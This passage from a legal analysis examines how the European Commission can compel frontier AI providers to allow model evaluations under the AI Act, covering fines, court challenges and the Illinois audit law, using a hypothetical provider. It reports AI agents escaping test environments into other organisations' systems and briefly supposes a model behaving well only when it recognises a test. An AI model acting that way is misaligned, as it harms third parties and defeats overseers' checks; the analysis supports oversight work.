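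That last criterion could be difficult to apply, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it under contract with developers. If the Commission wanted METR or Apollo to evaluate a Northmere model in spring 2027, it would have to consider that organisation's recent agreement with OpenAI, even though Northmere had no part in it. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an evaluator for having such a contract. But applying the criterion strictly would leave the Commission with a small pool of academics and its own staff, while applying it loosely would make it easy for providers to object to the choice of evaluator.

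Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. This should reassure a provider that has to give them access to its weights, although the regulation does not set a specific level of security.

A provider that doubts an expert's independence or qualifications can send the Commission "reasoned observations". The regulation gives the provider no veto, sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not pause the evaluation in the meantime. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Northmere could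 probably have an expert removed for owning shares in a competitor, but it would have little chance of removing a professor who had once criticised the company in a newspaper.

### Corrective measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

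A refusal of access affects these measures unevenly. The Commission can request risk mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. A provider that blocks the evaluation may therefore also prevent the finding needed for such a request. Article 93 does not set this condition for a request to restrict or withdraw the model, which needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". On this reading, if Northmere refused a test, it could avoid a request for better filters but still face a request to withdraw the model.

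The Commission would have to justify such a drastic step, and a refusal alone might not be enough. Its case would be stronger if the refusal had prevented it from checking other evidence of danger, such as a qualified alert or reports of serious incidents. No EU court has interpreted Article 93, so it is uncertain how far the Commission can rely on a refusal.

A provider that ignores one of the article's "requests" faces a fine. The Commission can also order urgent interim measures in some circumstances, even before it opens proceedings. But it cannot itself remove a model from a company's servers.

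### From preliminary findings to a fine

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, fails to comply with a request for information, ignores a requested measure, or fails to give access for an evaluation. Refusing access is itself an infringement, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule.

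A provider that refuses access because it honestly believes the decision is unlawful might still be fined, even if its lawyers agreed. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not avoid a fine on the ground that a lawyer had wrongly told it that its conduct was legal. Like EU competition law, the AI Act allows fines for infringements committed "intentionally or negligently", so the Commission would surely cite the case.

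The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The EUR 15 million limit applies when turnover is below EUR 500 million, so smaller companies can face a fine that is larger in proportion to their size. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 300 million, the maximum is 5% of turnover. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, it is 3%, or EUR 600 million.

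The actual fine may be much lower than the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If a provider's turnover doubles from EUR 20 billion to EUR 40 billion in the year of the decision, a maximum fine of EUR 600 million is only 1.5% of its current turnover. A company in a close race to release a model might accept that fine, though the publicity and the risk of a market restriction would still discourage refusal.

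Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The implementing regulation allows at least 21 days for this. The draft of March 2026 had proposed a minimum of 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The response may not exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes. The provider can request an extension before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether granting it would harm the investigation. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

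The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the provider can see more, including unredacted documents, but may not share the contents with the provider. Neither the provider nor these experts can see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

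This timing puts Northmere at a disadvantage when it decides whether to comply with an access decision. It will know the Commission's stated reasons, but the regulation gives it no right to see the evidence behind them. If an outside tester's report prompted the evaluation, Northmere may not see the report until it has refused access and the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The Commission can fairly answer that a provider who knew exactly what the evaluators were looking for could prepare the model for the test.

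A provider gains little by waiting for the case to expire. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

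These safeguards make it hard for a fine to affect a model's release. Suppose the Commission sends Northmere a request for information about Tern eight weeks before launch and allows three weeks for the answer. It finds the answer inadequate, spends a week consulting the AI Board and adopts an access decision with a two-week deadline. Northmere refuses, with two weeks left before launch. Even if the Commission issued its preliminary findings the same day, the 21 days for a reply would end a week after the launch. The Commission could have asked for information earlier, since providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But this example assumes an unusually fast regulator. It also assumes that the Act covers Tern before its release, which is disputed.

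### No raids or daily penalties over models

In EU competition cases, the Commission can search a company's offices and impose a penalty for each day it fails to comply. The AI Act gives the Commission neither power over providers of general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention inspections, and Article 101 authorises only fines. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" only in a sentence about fixing the amount, and does not allow the Commission to impose one.

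The implementing regulation adds to the confusion because its rules on limitation periods refer several times to periodic penalty payments. These references may be left over from the EU laws on which the Commission modelled the text. They could not create the missing power to impose such payments, which needs a basis in the Act itself.

The Commission does have both powers over certain AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) put the AI Office in charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or a company in the same group. The office also oversees systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A chatbot that Northmere builds on its own model would normally be covered. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing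 AI Office's exclusive competence*.

| Power | Over a general-purpose model | Over an AI system built on the provider's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Request that the provider must answer (Article 91) | Simple request, which the company may decline, or binding decision (Article 75a) |
| Technical access | Access decision (Article 92) | Order to give access to the system and explain it (Article 75a) |
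| Business premises | None | Enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms (Article 75a) |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover (Article 75c) |

This difference may explain why some accounts of the Commission's powers conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. That is correct for inspections concerning AI systems, as Mondaq also notes, but Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission a right to interview a model provider's employees. It can send the company written questions, and the company chooses who answers them.

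Daily penalties would help the Commission most against a company that can tolerate a long delay. *Article 75c* appears to cap them at 5% of average daily turnover, though the wording is clumsy. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, that is about EUR 2.7 million a day. At that cap, the penalties would take 219 days to equal a fine of 3% of annual turnover, whatever the company's size. A daily penalty stops when the company complies, so it gives the company a continuing reason to open the model, whereas a fine punishes a refusal after the fact.

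For models, the nearest substitute is another fine. A longer refusal can increase the fine, and the Act does not expressly prevent the Commission from adopting a second access decision and punishing a second refusal. A provider would object that it was being fined twice for the same conduct. The Commission would need to show that the second decision created a new duty, for instance because it concerned a later version of the model or a different risk.

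The Commission might also investigate a model through a product built on it. If it reasonably suspected that Northmere's chatbot broke the rules for AI systems, it could order access to the chatbot, inspect any office Northmere has in the EU and impose daily penalties if the company refused to submit to the investigation. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the AI Office use information from such an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes include supervising models, so officials could probably use what they found about the underlying model.

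This route is limited because the officials may enter only premises in the EU, and Northmere's weights and researchers are in California. There is also no product to investigate yet, because nobody has built one on Tern. If an investigation was ostensibly about a chatbot but every question concerned the model, a court would look closely at it. The recitals to the Omnibus warn the AI Office against using one of its general powers to escape the limits of a more specific one. That warning concerns the Office's powers over AI systems, but Northmere could invoke the same principle.

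### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August and Mondaq as 29 August. The earlier date fits the evidence better, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date probably comes from a social media post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that she confirmed the requests that weekend.

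The Commission sent requests about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients of either set of requests.

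Virkkunen later told journalists in Lisbon that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. That goes further than the text. Article 55 requires an evaluation that includes attempts to make the model misbehave, but it does not require outsiders to carry it out. The requirement for external evaluators comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which allows exceptions. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore turn away every private tester and still argue that it had met its duty by other means, though it could not use that argument against an access decision.

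The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had briefed the Commission before its powers began, according to Foo (2026). Reports differ on when the AI Office sent the further questions. Virkkunen said at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November that it had sent them the previous Friday (6 November). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, says the Commission approached the companies in October. There may have been an earlier contact that Virkkunen did not mention, but her statement is better evidence for the November questions because she made it on the record within days.

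The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

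Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a strong argument for going beyond questionnaires, because a request for information can reveal only what a company knows or can find out, while an evaluation can produce new information. These gaps could also help the Commission show that the information it had received was "insufficient", which is the condition for conducting an evaluation to check compliance.

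In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This suggests that it had not adopted an access decision against either company, and it had not announced one against any provider by then. Its demanding rules on access to weights and infrastructure therefore remained untested more than three months after the first requests.

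Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can lead to a fine, but would not itself give the Commission access to a model. The Commission can adopt an access decision before or after it opens proceedings. Bloomberg's account suggests that the planned cases concern how the companies assessed their risks, not a refusal to cooperate. If the Commission finds the written replies inadequate, it could demand access while the proceedings continue.

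Some groups want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about their computing power and test results. Fortune reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. It is hard to judge whether that is enough, but a team that must also handle copyright and dozens of questionnaires could not run many deep evaluations at once.

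### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The planned proceedings raise a legal problem because the agents escaped during the companies' own tests, and the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the Act needed an update to cover technology still in testing. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

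The companies can argue from these provisions that if an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, its developer has no duty to evaluate it or report its incidents, and the Commission cannot demand access to it. The exemption lets companies experiment without a regulator's permission, and reading it narrowly could discourage the early testing that reveals dangers.

Article 55, however, supports applying the Act before a model is released. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before release. The duty to notify the Commission of an advanced model also begins while the company is still developing it. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents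 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would rely on this reading of the Act.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. The agents attacked real organisations, but an agent escaping from what was supposed to be a simulation does not fit that definition well.

Much probably depends on which model the company was testing. If it already sold the model in the EU, the exemption should not apply, since it ends when the model reaches the market. If the model was new and unreleased, the company has a strong argument from the Act's text that the exemption applies. Updated versions of a released model fall in between. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's life begins with its large initial training run and that anything the provider later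 develops from it is still the same model. On that view, an internal version of a released model might already be subject to the Act. The guidelines do not bind the EU courts, which have not ruled on the point.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents, but this does not settle whether they had to, because a company may report as a precaution without accepting that it was obliged to. If either company is fined, it has good reason to raise the exemption in court.

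If Tern comes from a new training run and no customer in the EU can use it, Northmere can answer an access decision by arguing that Tern is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act. The argument is weaker if Tern is a further-trained version of a model that Northmere already sells in the EU. In either case, the argument stops applying on the day Tern launches in the EU, because the Commission can then demand access to it as a model on the market.

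## Can a provider challenge an EU access decision before the case ends?

A provider that receives an access decision can almost certainly challenge it in court straight away, but it must normally give access to its model while the case is pending. Article 263 TFEU lets a company ask the EU courts to annul a legally binding act of an EU institution that is addressed to it. The company can argue that the institution had no power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the law in some other way or misused its powers. The General Court hears the case first, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

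By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any access decision under the AI Act. The best guide to how the courts would treat one is their case law on competition and foreign subsidies, where the Commission has similar powers.

### Which steps a provider can challenge

The leading case on timing is the Court of Justice's judgment in *IBM/Commission*, Case 60/81 (1981). After investigating IBM's sales practices for several years, the Commission opened formal proceedings and sent the company a statement of objections, which set out the infringements it suspected. IBM asked the Court to annul both steps, partly because most of the conduct had taken place in the United States. The Court declined to hear the case. It held that a company can challenge an act that binds it and distinctly changes its legal position, whatever the act is called. In a multi-stage procedure, normally only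 the final measure, which settles the institution's position, meets this test.

IBM pointed out that the objections forced it to defend itself, brought it a step closer to a fine and restarted the limitation period. The Court regarded these as the ordinary effects of any procedural step. It distinguished a case in which the Court of Justice (1967) had let cement makers challenge a Commission letter that took away their protection from fines. IBM also lost little by waiting, because it could raise any procedural defect in a challenge to the final decision.

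The judgment allows an exception for an act that has binding effects and concludes a "special procedure" separate from the main one. Competition decisions that demand information or order an inspection qualify. The company must answer the questions or admit the inspectors at once, whether or not the Commission ever finds an infringement. If the Commission drops the case, there will be no final decision to challenge. The competition rule quoted in McCann FitzGerald's *EU Court Provides Ad Hoc Solution for Privacy Concerns* requires a decision demanding information to state the company's right to court review. Article 92(4) of the AI Act does not require this notice, but the right comes from the Treaty and does not depend on the notice.

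The table applies the test to the steps the Commission can take under the AI Act. "Settled" means the courts have long applied the same principle to an equivalent step in competition law, and "inferred" means the AI Act's step has no exact equivalent there.

| Step | Open to challenge at once? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request about an AI system (Article 75a) | No, because the company may decline to answer | Settled |
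| Request made by decision about an AI system (Article 75a) | Yes | Settled |
| Request for information about a model (Article 91) | Probably | Inferred |
| Invitation to a structured dialogue | No | Inferred, with little doubt |
| Access decision (Article 92) | Almost certainly | Inferred |
| Opening of proceedings, or preliminary findings | No | Settled |
| Fine (Article 101) | Yes | Settled |

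An access decision closely resembles an inspection decision. It orders the provider to act by a fixed date, and the provider faces a fine if it doesn't. The AI Act calls an access decision a "request", but the European Commission's implementing regulation calls it a decision, and after *IBM* the label matters little.

Requests for information under Article 91 are harder to classify. The AI Office headed its first ones "simple" requests, but a model provider must answer them or risk a fine, so they look more like binding decisions. *Deutsche Post* (2011), a state aid case, supports this view. The Court of Justice allowed a challenge to a Commission order for information even though the order carried no specific penalty. The Commission could still argue that the heading shows it did not intend to bind anyone, but that would be hard to reconcile with later fining a company for not answering.

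Bloomberg has reported that the Commission plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' escapes. Under *IBM*, neither company could challenge the opening itself. Each would have to wait for a fine or another binding act before arguing in court that the AI Act does not cover internal tests. The Court left open whether a company could sue earlier over a step that lacked "even the appearance of legality", but a serious disagreement about how to read the Act would not meet that standard.

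The Court has recently shown some willingness to review decisions taken partway through a procedure. In February 2026 it allowed WhatsApp to challenge a decision of the European Data Protection Board, according to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*. The Board's decision bound the Irish data protection authority, which then adopted the final decision against WhatsApp.

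If the Commission refuses to show a provider documents from its file, the provider must wait for the final decision before it can challenge the refusal, under the rule that the Court of First Instance applied in *Cimenteries CBR SA, Blue Circle Industries plc* (1992). But if the Commission decides to show the provider's own confidential information to someone else, the provider can probably sue immediately. The Court of Justice allowed such a challenge in *AKZO Chemie* (1986), because a later judgment could not undo the disclosure. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least a week between notification of the decision and the disclosure, which is just long enough to ask a judge to stop it.

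### The two-month deadline

A company has two months from notification to bring its action, and the General Court's rules add ten days for distance. If Northmere received an access decision on 1 March, it would have until 11 May. But it would have to act much sooner, since the Commission might want access within two weeks.

A company that clearly could have challenged a decision but missed the deadline generally cannot dispute that decision's legality later. If Northmere ignored an access decision and sued only after the Commission fined it, it could still argue that it had given adequate access or that the fine was too high, but probably not that the Commission had no right to the weights. A company can, however, wait until the end of the case to raise defects in purely preparatory steps.

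The Commission itself used this point against IBM, arguing that if companies could challenge every step, they would have to do so or be bound by it. Because the status of an Article 91 request is uncertain, anyone who receives one faces this problem in practice. A provider with a serious objection should probably sue within the two months, even though the court may reject the action as premature. For the companies that received the first requests in late August 2026, the deadline passed in early November.

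### What the court would examine

The court would begin with the Commission's stated reasons. In *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a decision because its reasons were inadequate. The decision, from March 2011, had sent the German cement maker a very long questionnaire as part of an inquiry into suspected cartels. It described the suspected infringements too briefly, vaguely and generically for the company to see why the Commission needed so much information. The Commission had begun inspections more than two years earlier, so by then it should have known enough to be specific.

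An access decision to check compliance would also follow earlier inquiries, because the Commission can make one only if the answers to an information request were insufficient. The Commission would therefore have to explain what was missing from Northmere's answers. Stating only that "the information provided does not allow a full assessment" would be risky. Citing Northmere's failure to report how Tern performs without its filters would be much safer and would not reveal the Commission's test prompts.

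The Commission does not have to prove its suspicions first. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 opinion on Meta's dispute with the Commission. In it, Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court, wrote that the Commission must identify the subject of its investigation and the suspected infringement, but need not show at that stage that every document is relevant. The judges do sometimes reject thin reasoning. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's designation as a "gatekeeper" for Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Straits Times' *Court rules EU must drop strict curbs on Facebook Marketplace* reports that the court found, among other errors, that the Commission's case "lacks sufficient reasoning".

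Northmere could next argue that the access was unnecessary or disproportionate. The European Commission's regulation limits access to the elements of a model "necessary" for the evaluation, so Northmere could contest each kind of access separately. If the Commission suspected only that Tern's filters failed to block simple requests for help with a cyberattack, it could test this through an API and would struggle to justify asking for the weights. If it suspected that Tern behaved well only when it recognised a test, the Commission could much more easily defend asking for access to the model's internals.

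A court would probably allow the Commission some room for error. Courthouse News reports that the General Court, ruling against Meta in 2023, wrote that "Certainty cannot be required from the Commission". The Commission would need a plausible link between the access and the suspected problem, but would not have to show that the weights would reveal anything. It could still lose on proportionality if a less intrusive method would work equally well. Northmere's best argument on that point would be a concrete alternative, such as letting the evaluators run their own tests on the weights inside its data centre without copying them.

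Northmere could also check whether the AI Office consulted the AI Board before the evaluation, as Article 92 requires. A failure to consult could be enough for a court to annul the decision, but the Commission could then consult the Board and adopt the same decision again.

### Does the implementing regulation go too far?

Northmere might argue that the implementing regulation lets the Commission demand more than the Act does. Article 92(3) of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, names only APIs and source code, while the regulation also lists weights and hosting infrastructure. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail needed to apply a law uniformly but may not amend or supplement the law.

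The deadline for a direct challenge to the regulation passed in October 2026, and a provider would have struggled to bring one anyway because the regulation affects it only once the Commission adopts an access decision. But a provider that challenges an access decision can still argue, under Article 277 TFEU, that the provisions behind it are unlawful. This is known as a plea of illegality. If the court agrees, it disregards those provisions in that case and annuls the decision to the extent that it depends on them.

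Northmere could argue that lawmakers would have named weights in Article 92 if they had meant to cover them, since Article 53(2) of the Act names them when it describes open-source models. The Commission would answer that Article 92 mentions source code only as an example, after the word "including", and that a power over "the model" naturally covers its weights. The Commission's argument is stronger, at least where evaluators only examine or run the weights.

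Northmere could more easily resist a demand for a copy of the weights, because the regulation allows "access to model weights" and does not mention copies. But this is mainly an objection to a particular access decision, and Northmere could raise it as a proportionality argument without challenging the regulation itself.

The plea of illegality also has a weakness. If Article 92(3) covers the access the Commission wants, the regulation has added nothing unlawful. The Commission could also defend its decision by relying directly on the Act. Northmere would therefore have to persuade the court that the Act does not allow the access, and if it did, it might win without the plea.

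### The duty continues while the case is pending

Under Article 278 TFEU, suing does not suspend the duty to give access, because the courts presume that acts of the EU institutions are lawful. Northmere would have to give access to Tern by the Commission's deadline unless the President of the General Court suspended the decision. Northmere could apply for suspension only if it had also brought an action for annulment.

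The General Court President's order in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) sets out the test for suspending a decision. The company must show a prima facie case, which requires at least one legal argument that does not look unfounded at first sight. A difficult legal question that needs full examination is enough. The company must also show urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. If it fails to show either, the President dismisses the application. Otherwise, the President weighs the interests on each side, asking whether a later annulment could reverse the effects of compliance and whether a suspension would make the decision pointless if the company eventually lost.

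The first company to challenge an access decision could probably show a prima facie case, since it would raise new questions about weights and perhaps about unreleased models. It would find urgency much harder to prove.

### Facebook's partial success

In May 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to produce internal documents containing certain search terms, as part of two competition investigations. The order covered documents handled by three managers, and the terms included phrases as common as "for free" and "shut down". Facebook could be fined EUR 8 million a day for not complying, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). It asked the General Court to annul the decisions and to suspend them in the meantime.

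On 24 July 2020, the President provisionally suspended the decision until he could rule on the request for suspension (General Court, 2020). Competition Intelligence (2020) reports that in two orders on 29 October, he found that Facebook's legal challenge might succeed because the search terms were so broad, and that the request was urgent for documents containing sensitive personal data. Officials might otherwise have read private information about employees that had nothing to do with the investigation.

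Under his order, documents that were unconnected with Facebook's business and contained sensitive personal data had to go into a virtual data room, a secure online space open to as few investigators as possible, according to HSF Kramer's *Handle with care* (2020). Noerr's *European court proposes ad hoc virtual data room in Facebook case* explains that officials could look at the documents only with an equal number of Facebook's lawyers present. The suspension applied only to these documents, and only until the procedure was in place. Facebook had to produce the rest. This may be why Alessi (2026) describes the request for suspension as rejected, although Facebook obtained a protection that mattered to its employees.

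The Commission added the data room to its decisions in December 2020. On 24 May 2023 the General Court dismissed Meta's challenges in full. Meta had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary or that the data room failed to protect sensitive data adequately, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023). Meta appealed, and in February 2026, nearly six years after the Commission first asked for the documents, the Advocate General proposed that the Court of Justice dismiss both appeals. The judges, who are not bound by his opinion, then began deliberating.

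### Why Nuctech failed

Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, sought much broader relief. In April 2024 Commission officials inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers payments from non-EU governments that distort competition in the EU. They asked for employees' mailboxes. Nuctech replied that its parent company stored them on servers in China and that handing them over could break Chinese law. On 29 May it asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it until the court ruled.

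The President rejected the request for suspension on 12 August. Nuctech had stated three of its five legal arguments without developing them. It had not shown that it lacked access to the mailboxes, which employees might have been able to open on their laptops. The President also observed that companies could frustrate investigations if storing data abroad put it out of the Commission's reach. Northmere should expect the same answer if it argues that Tern's weights are in California.

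Nuctech's evidence of harm was also weak. The press had already reported the inspection, so a suspension could not prevent the damage to its reputation. Financial losses count as irreparable only in exceptional cases, such as when they threaten the company's survival, and Nuctech supplied no figures for its corporate group. Disclosing state secrets without permission could lead to prison under Chinese law, but Nuctech had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that it had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and been refused.

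Nuctech lost again on appeal in March 2025, this time solely for lack of urgency. It then had to comply or risk a fine, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*. The Commission moved its investigation to the in-depth phase in December 2025.

A developer facing American export controls could bring better evidence than Nuctech did. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, which is the kind of obstacle Nuctech failed to document. If Northmere applied for permission to open Tern to EU evaluators and received a written refusal, with criminal penalties for going ahead, it would have a much stronger claim to urgency. It might still fail, because the President in *Nuctech* wrote that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use foreign law to avoid its rules.

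### What a request about a model might look like

Northmere would do better to follow Facebook's example and ask for protection during the evaluation. It could ask the President to suspend only the demand for a copy of the weights, while still letting the evaluators query Tern. It would need specific evidence, such as who would hold the copy, why their security was inadequate and what harm a leak would cause. A general warning that the weights are valuable would fail for the same reason as Nuctech's claims about its finances.

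Judges recognise that some disclosures are irreversible. In February 2025 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice temporarily suspended the Commission's duty to disclose who had negotiated its Covid-19 vaccine contracts (IEU Monitoring, 2025). That disclosure would have made the names public, whereas the Commission's evaluators must keep what they learn confidential, so Northmere would have to explain why confidentiality was not enough.

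The timing could matter more than the legal test. Nuctech waited 75 days for its answer, longer than the eight weeks before Tern's launch. If the President provisionally suspended an access decision, as he did for 97 days in Facebook's case, Northmere could release Tern before the Commission tested it, even if Northmere's arguments later proved weak. The Commission should therefore explain from the start what it would lose by testing Tern only after release, because a suspension that defeats the purpose of the test would be hard to consider temporary. If the Commission could learn the same things after the launch, a short suspension would be reasonable.

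An annulment would only partly help a provider that had already complied. The Commission generally could not use the results of an unlawful evaluation as evidence against Northmere, but its experts would still know what they had learned. Northmere could also claim damages, but it would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, which is a demanding test.

### Challenging a fine

A provider can also refuse access, challenge the access decision within the two months and wait to see whether the Commission fines it. This is less risky than it was for Facebook, because the AI Act has no daily penalty for refusing access to a model. If the court later annulled the decision, a fine for disobeying it would lose its basis. But *HeidelbergCement* took almost five years from the questionnaire to the final judgment, so a provider could face a fine long before it knew whether its refusal was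 justified.

The EU courts have more power over fines than over access decisions. If the General Court finds an access decision unlawful, it can annul all or part of the decision but cannot write new terms of access. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own view of the right amount, even if the Commission made no legal error. If Northmere had offered evaluators everything except a copy of the weights, the court might uphold the finding against it but reduce the fine.

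The EU courts rarely increase fines, but in 2007 the lower court slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF. Challenging a fine does not suspend the duty to pay it either. In competition cases, companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee until the judgment, and Northmere would probably have to do the same.

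## What do US state audit laws do about a refusal?

Illinois is the first US state to require developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor. A company that refuses an audit risks a much smaller penalty than in the EU and can still sell its models in the state. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The state senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later.

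### Who needs an auditor, and what the auditor can see

The duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would not have to be audited, however capable its model. Suppose Northmere meets both conditions.

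Northmere must retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. Northmere chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This would clearly exclude a firm that owned shares in Northmere, but because the Act does not define "financial interest", it is less clear whether it would exclude a business partner, as Accenture is for Anthropic.

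The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet these conditions at first. Financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

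The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

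None of this would help the testers who want 20 days with Tern before its launch. An annual audit mostly examines what a company has already done, and the right of access covers "materials" without mentioning the model itself. An auditor who wanted to rerun one of Northmere's safety tests could argue that access to Tern was reasonably necessary to check the published result. Northmere could answer that the test records were enough.

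### Does the audit cover the whole Act?

Law firms disagree about what the auditor has to check. Latham & Watkins, Cooley, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole Illinois Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of only the framework requirements, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes one of only the section of the Act on frameworks.

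DLA Piper's description is closest to the text, which calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. The choice of "Section" looks deliberate, because the same subsection uses "this Act" when it describes the published materials that the auditor may see. Section 10 is headed "Frontier AI framework", but it also contains the rules on transparency reports for new models, regular summaries of the risks of internal use, false statements, redactions and the audit itself.

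The audit therefore leaves out the separate sections on reporting critical safety incidents, filing disclosure statements and protecting whistleblowers. Section 17 suggests otherwise, because it allows a federal standard to replace the Illinois rules only if it requires audits of risk assessments "and critical safety incident reporting" that are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Some legislators may have believed that their own audit covered incident reporting too, but that is a weak reason to disregard the words "this Section".

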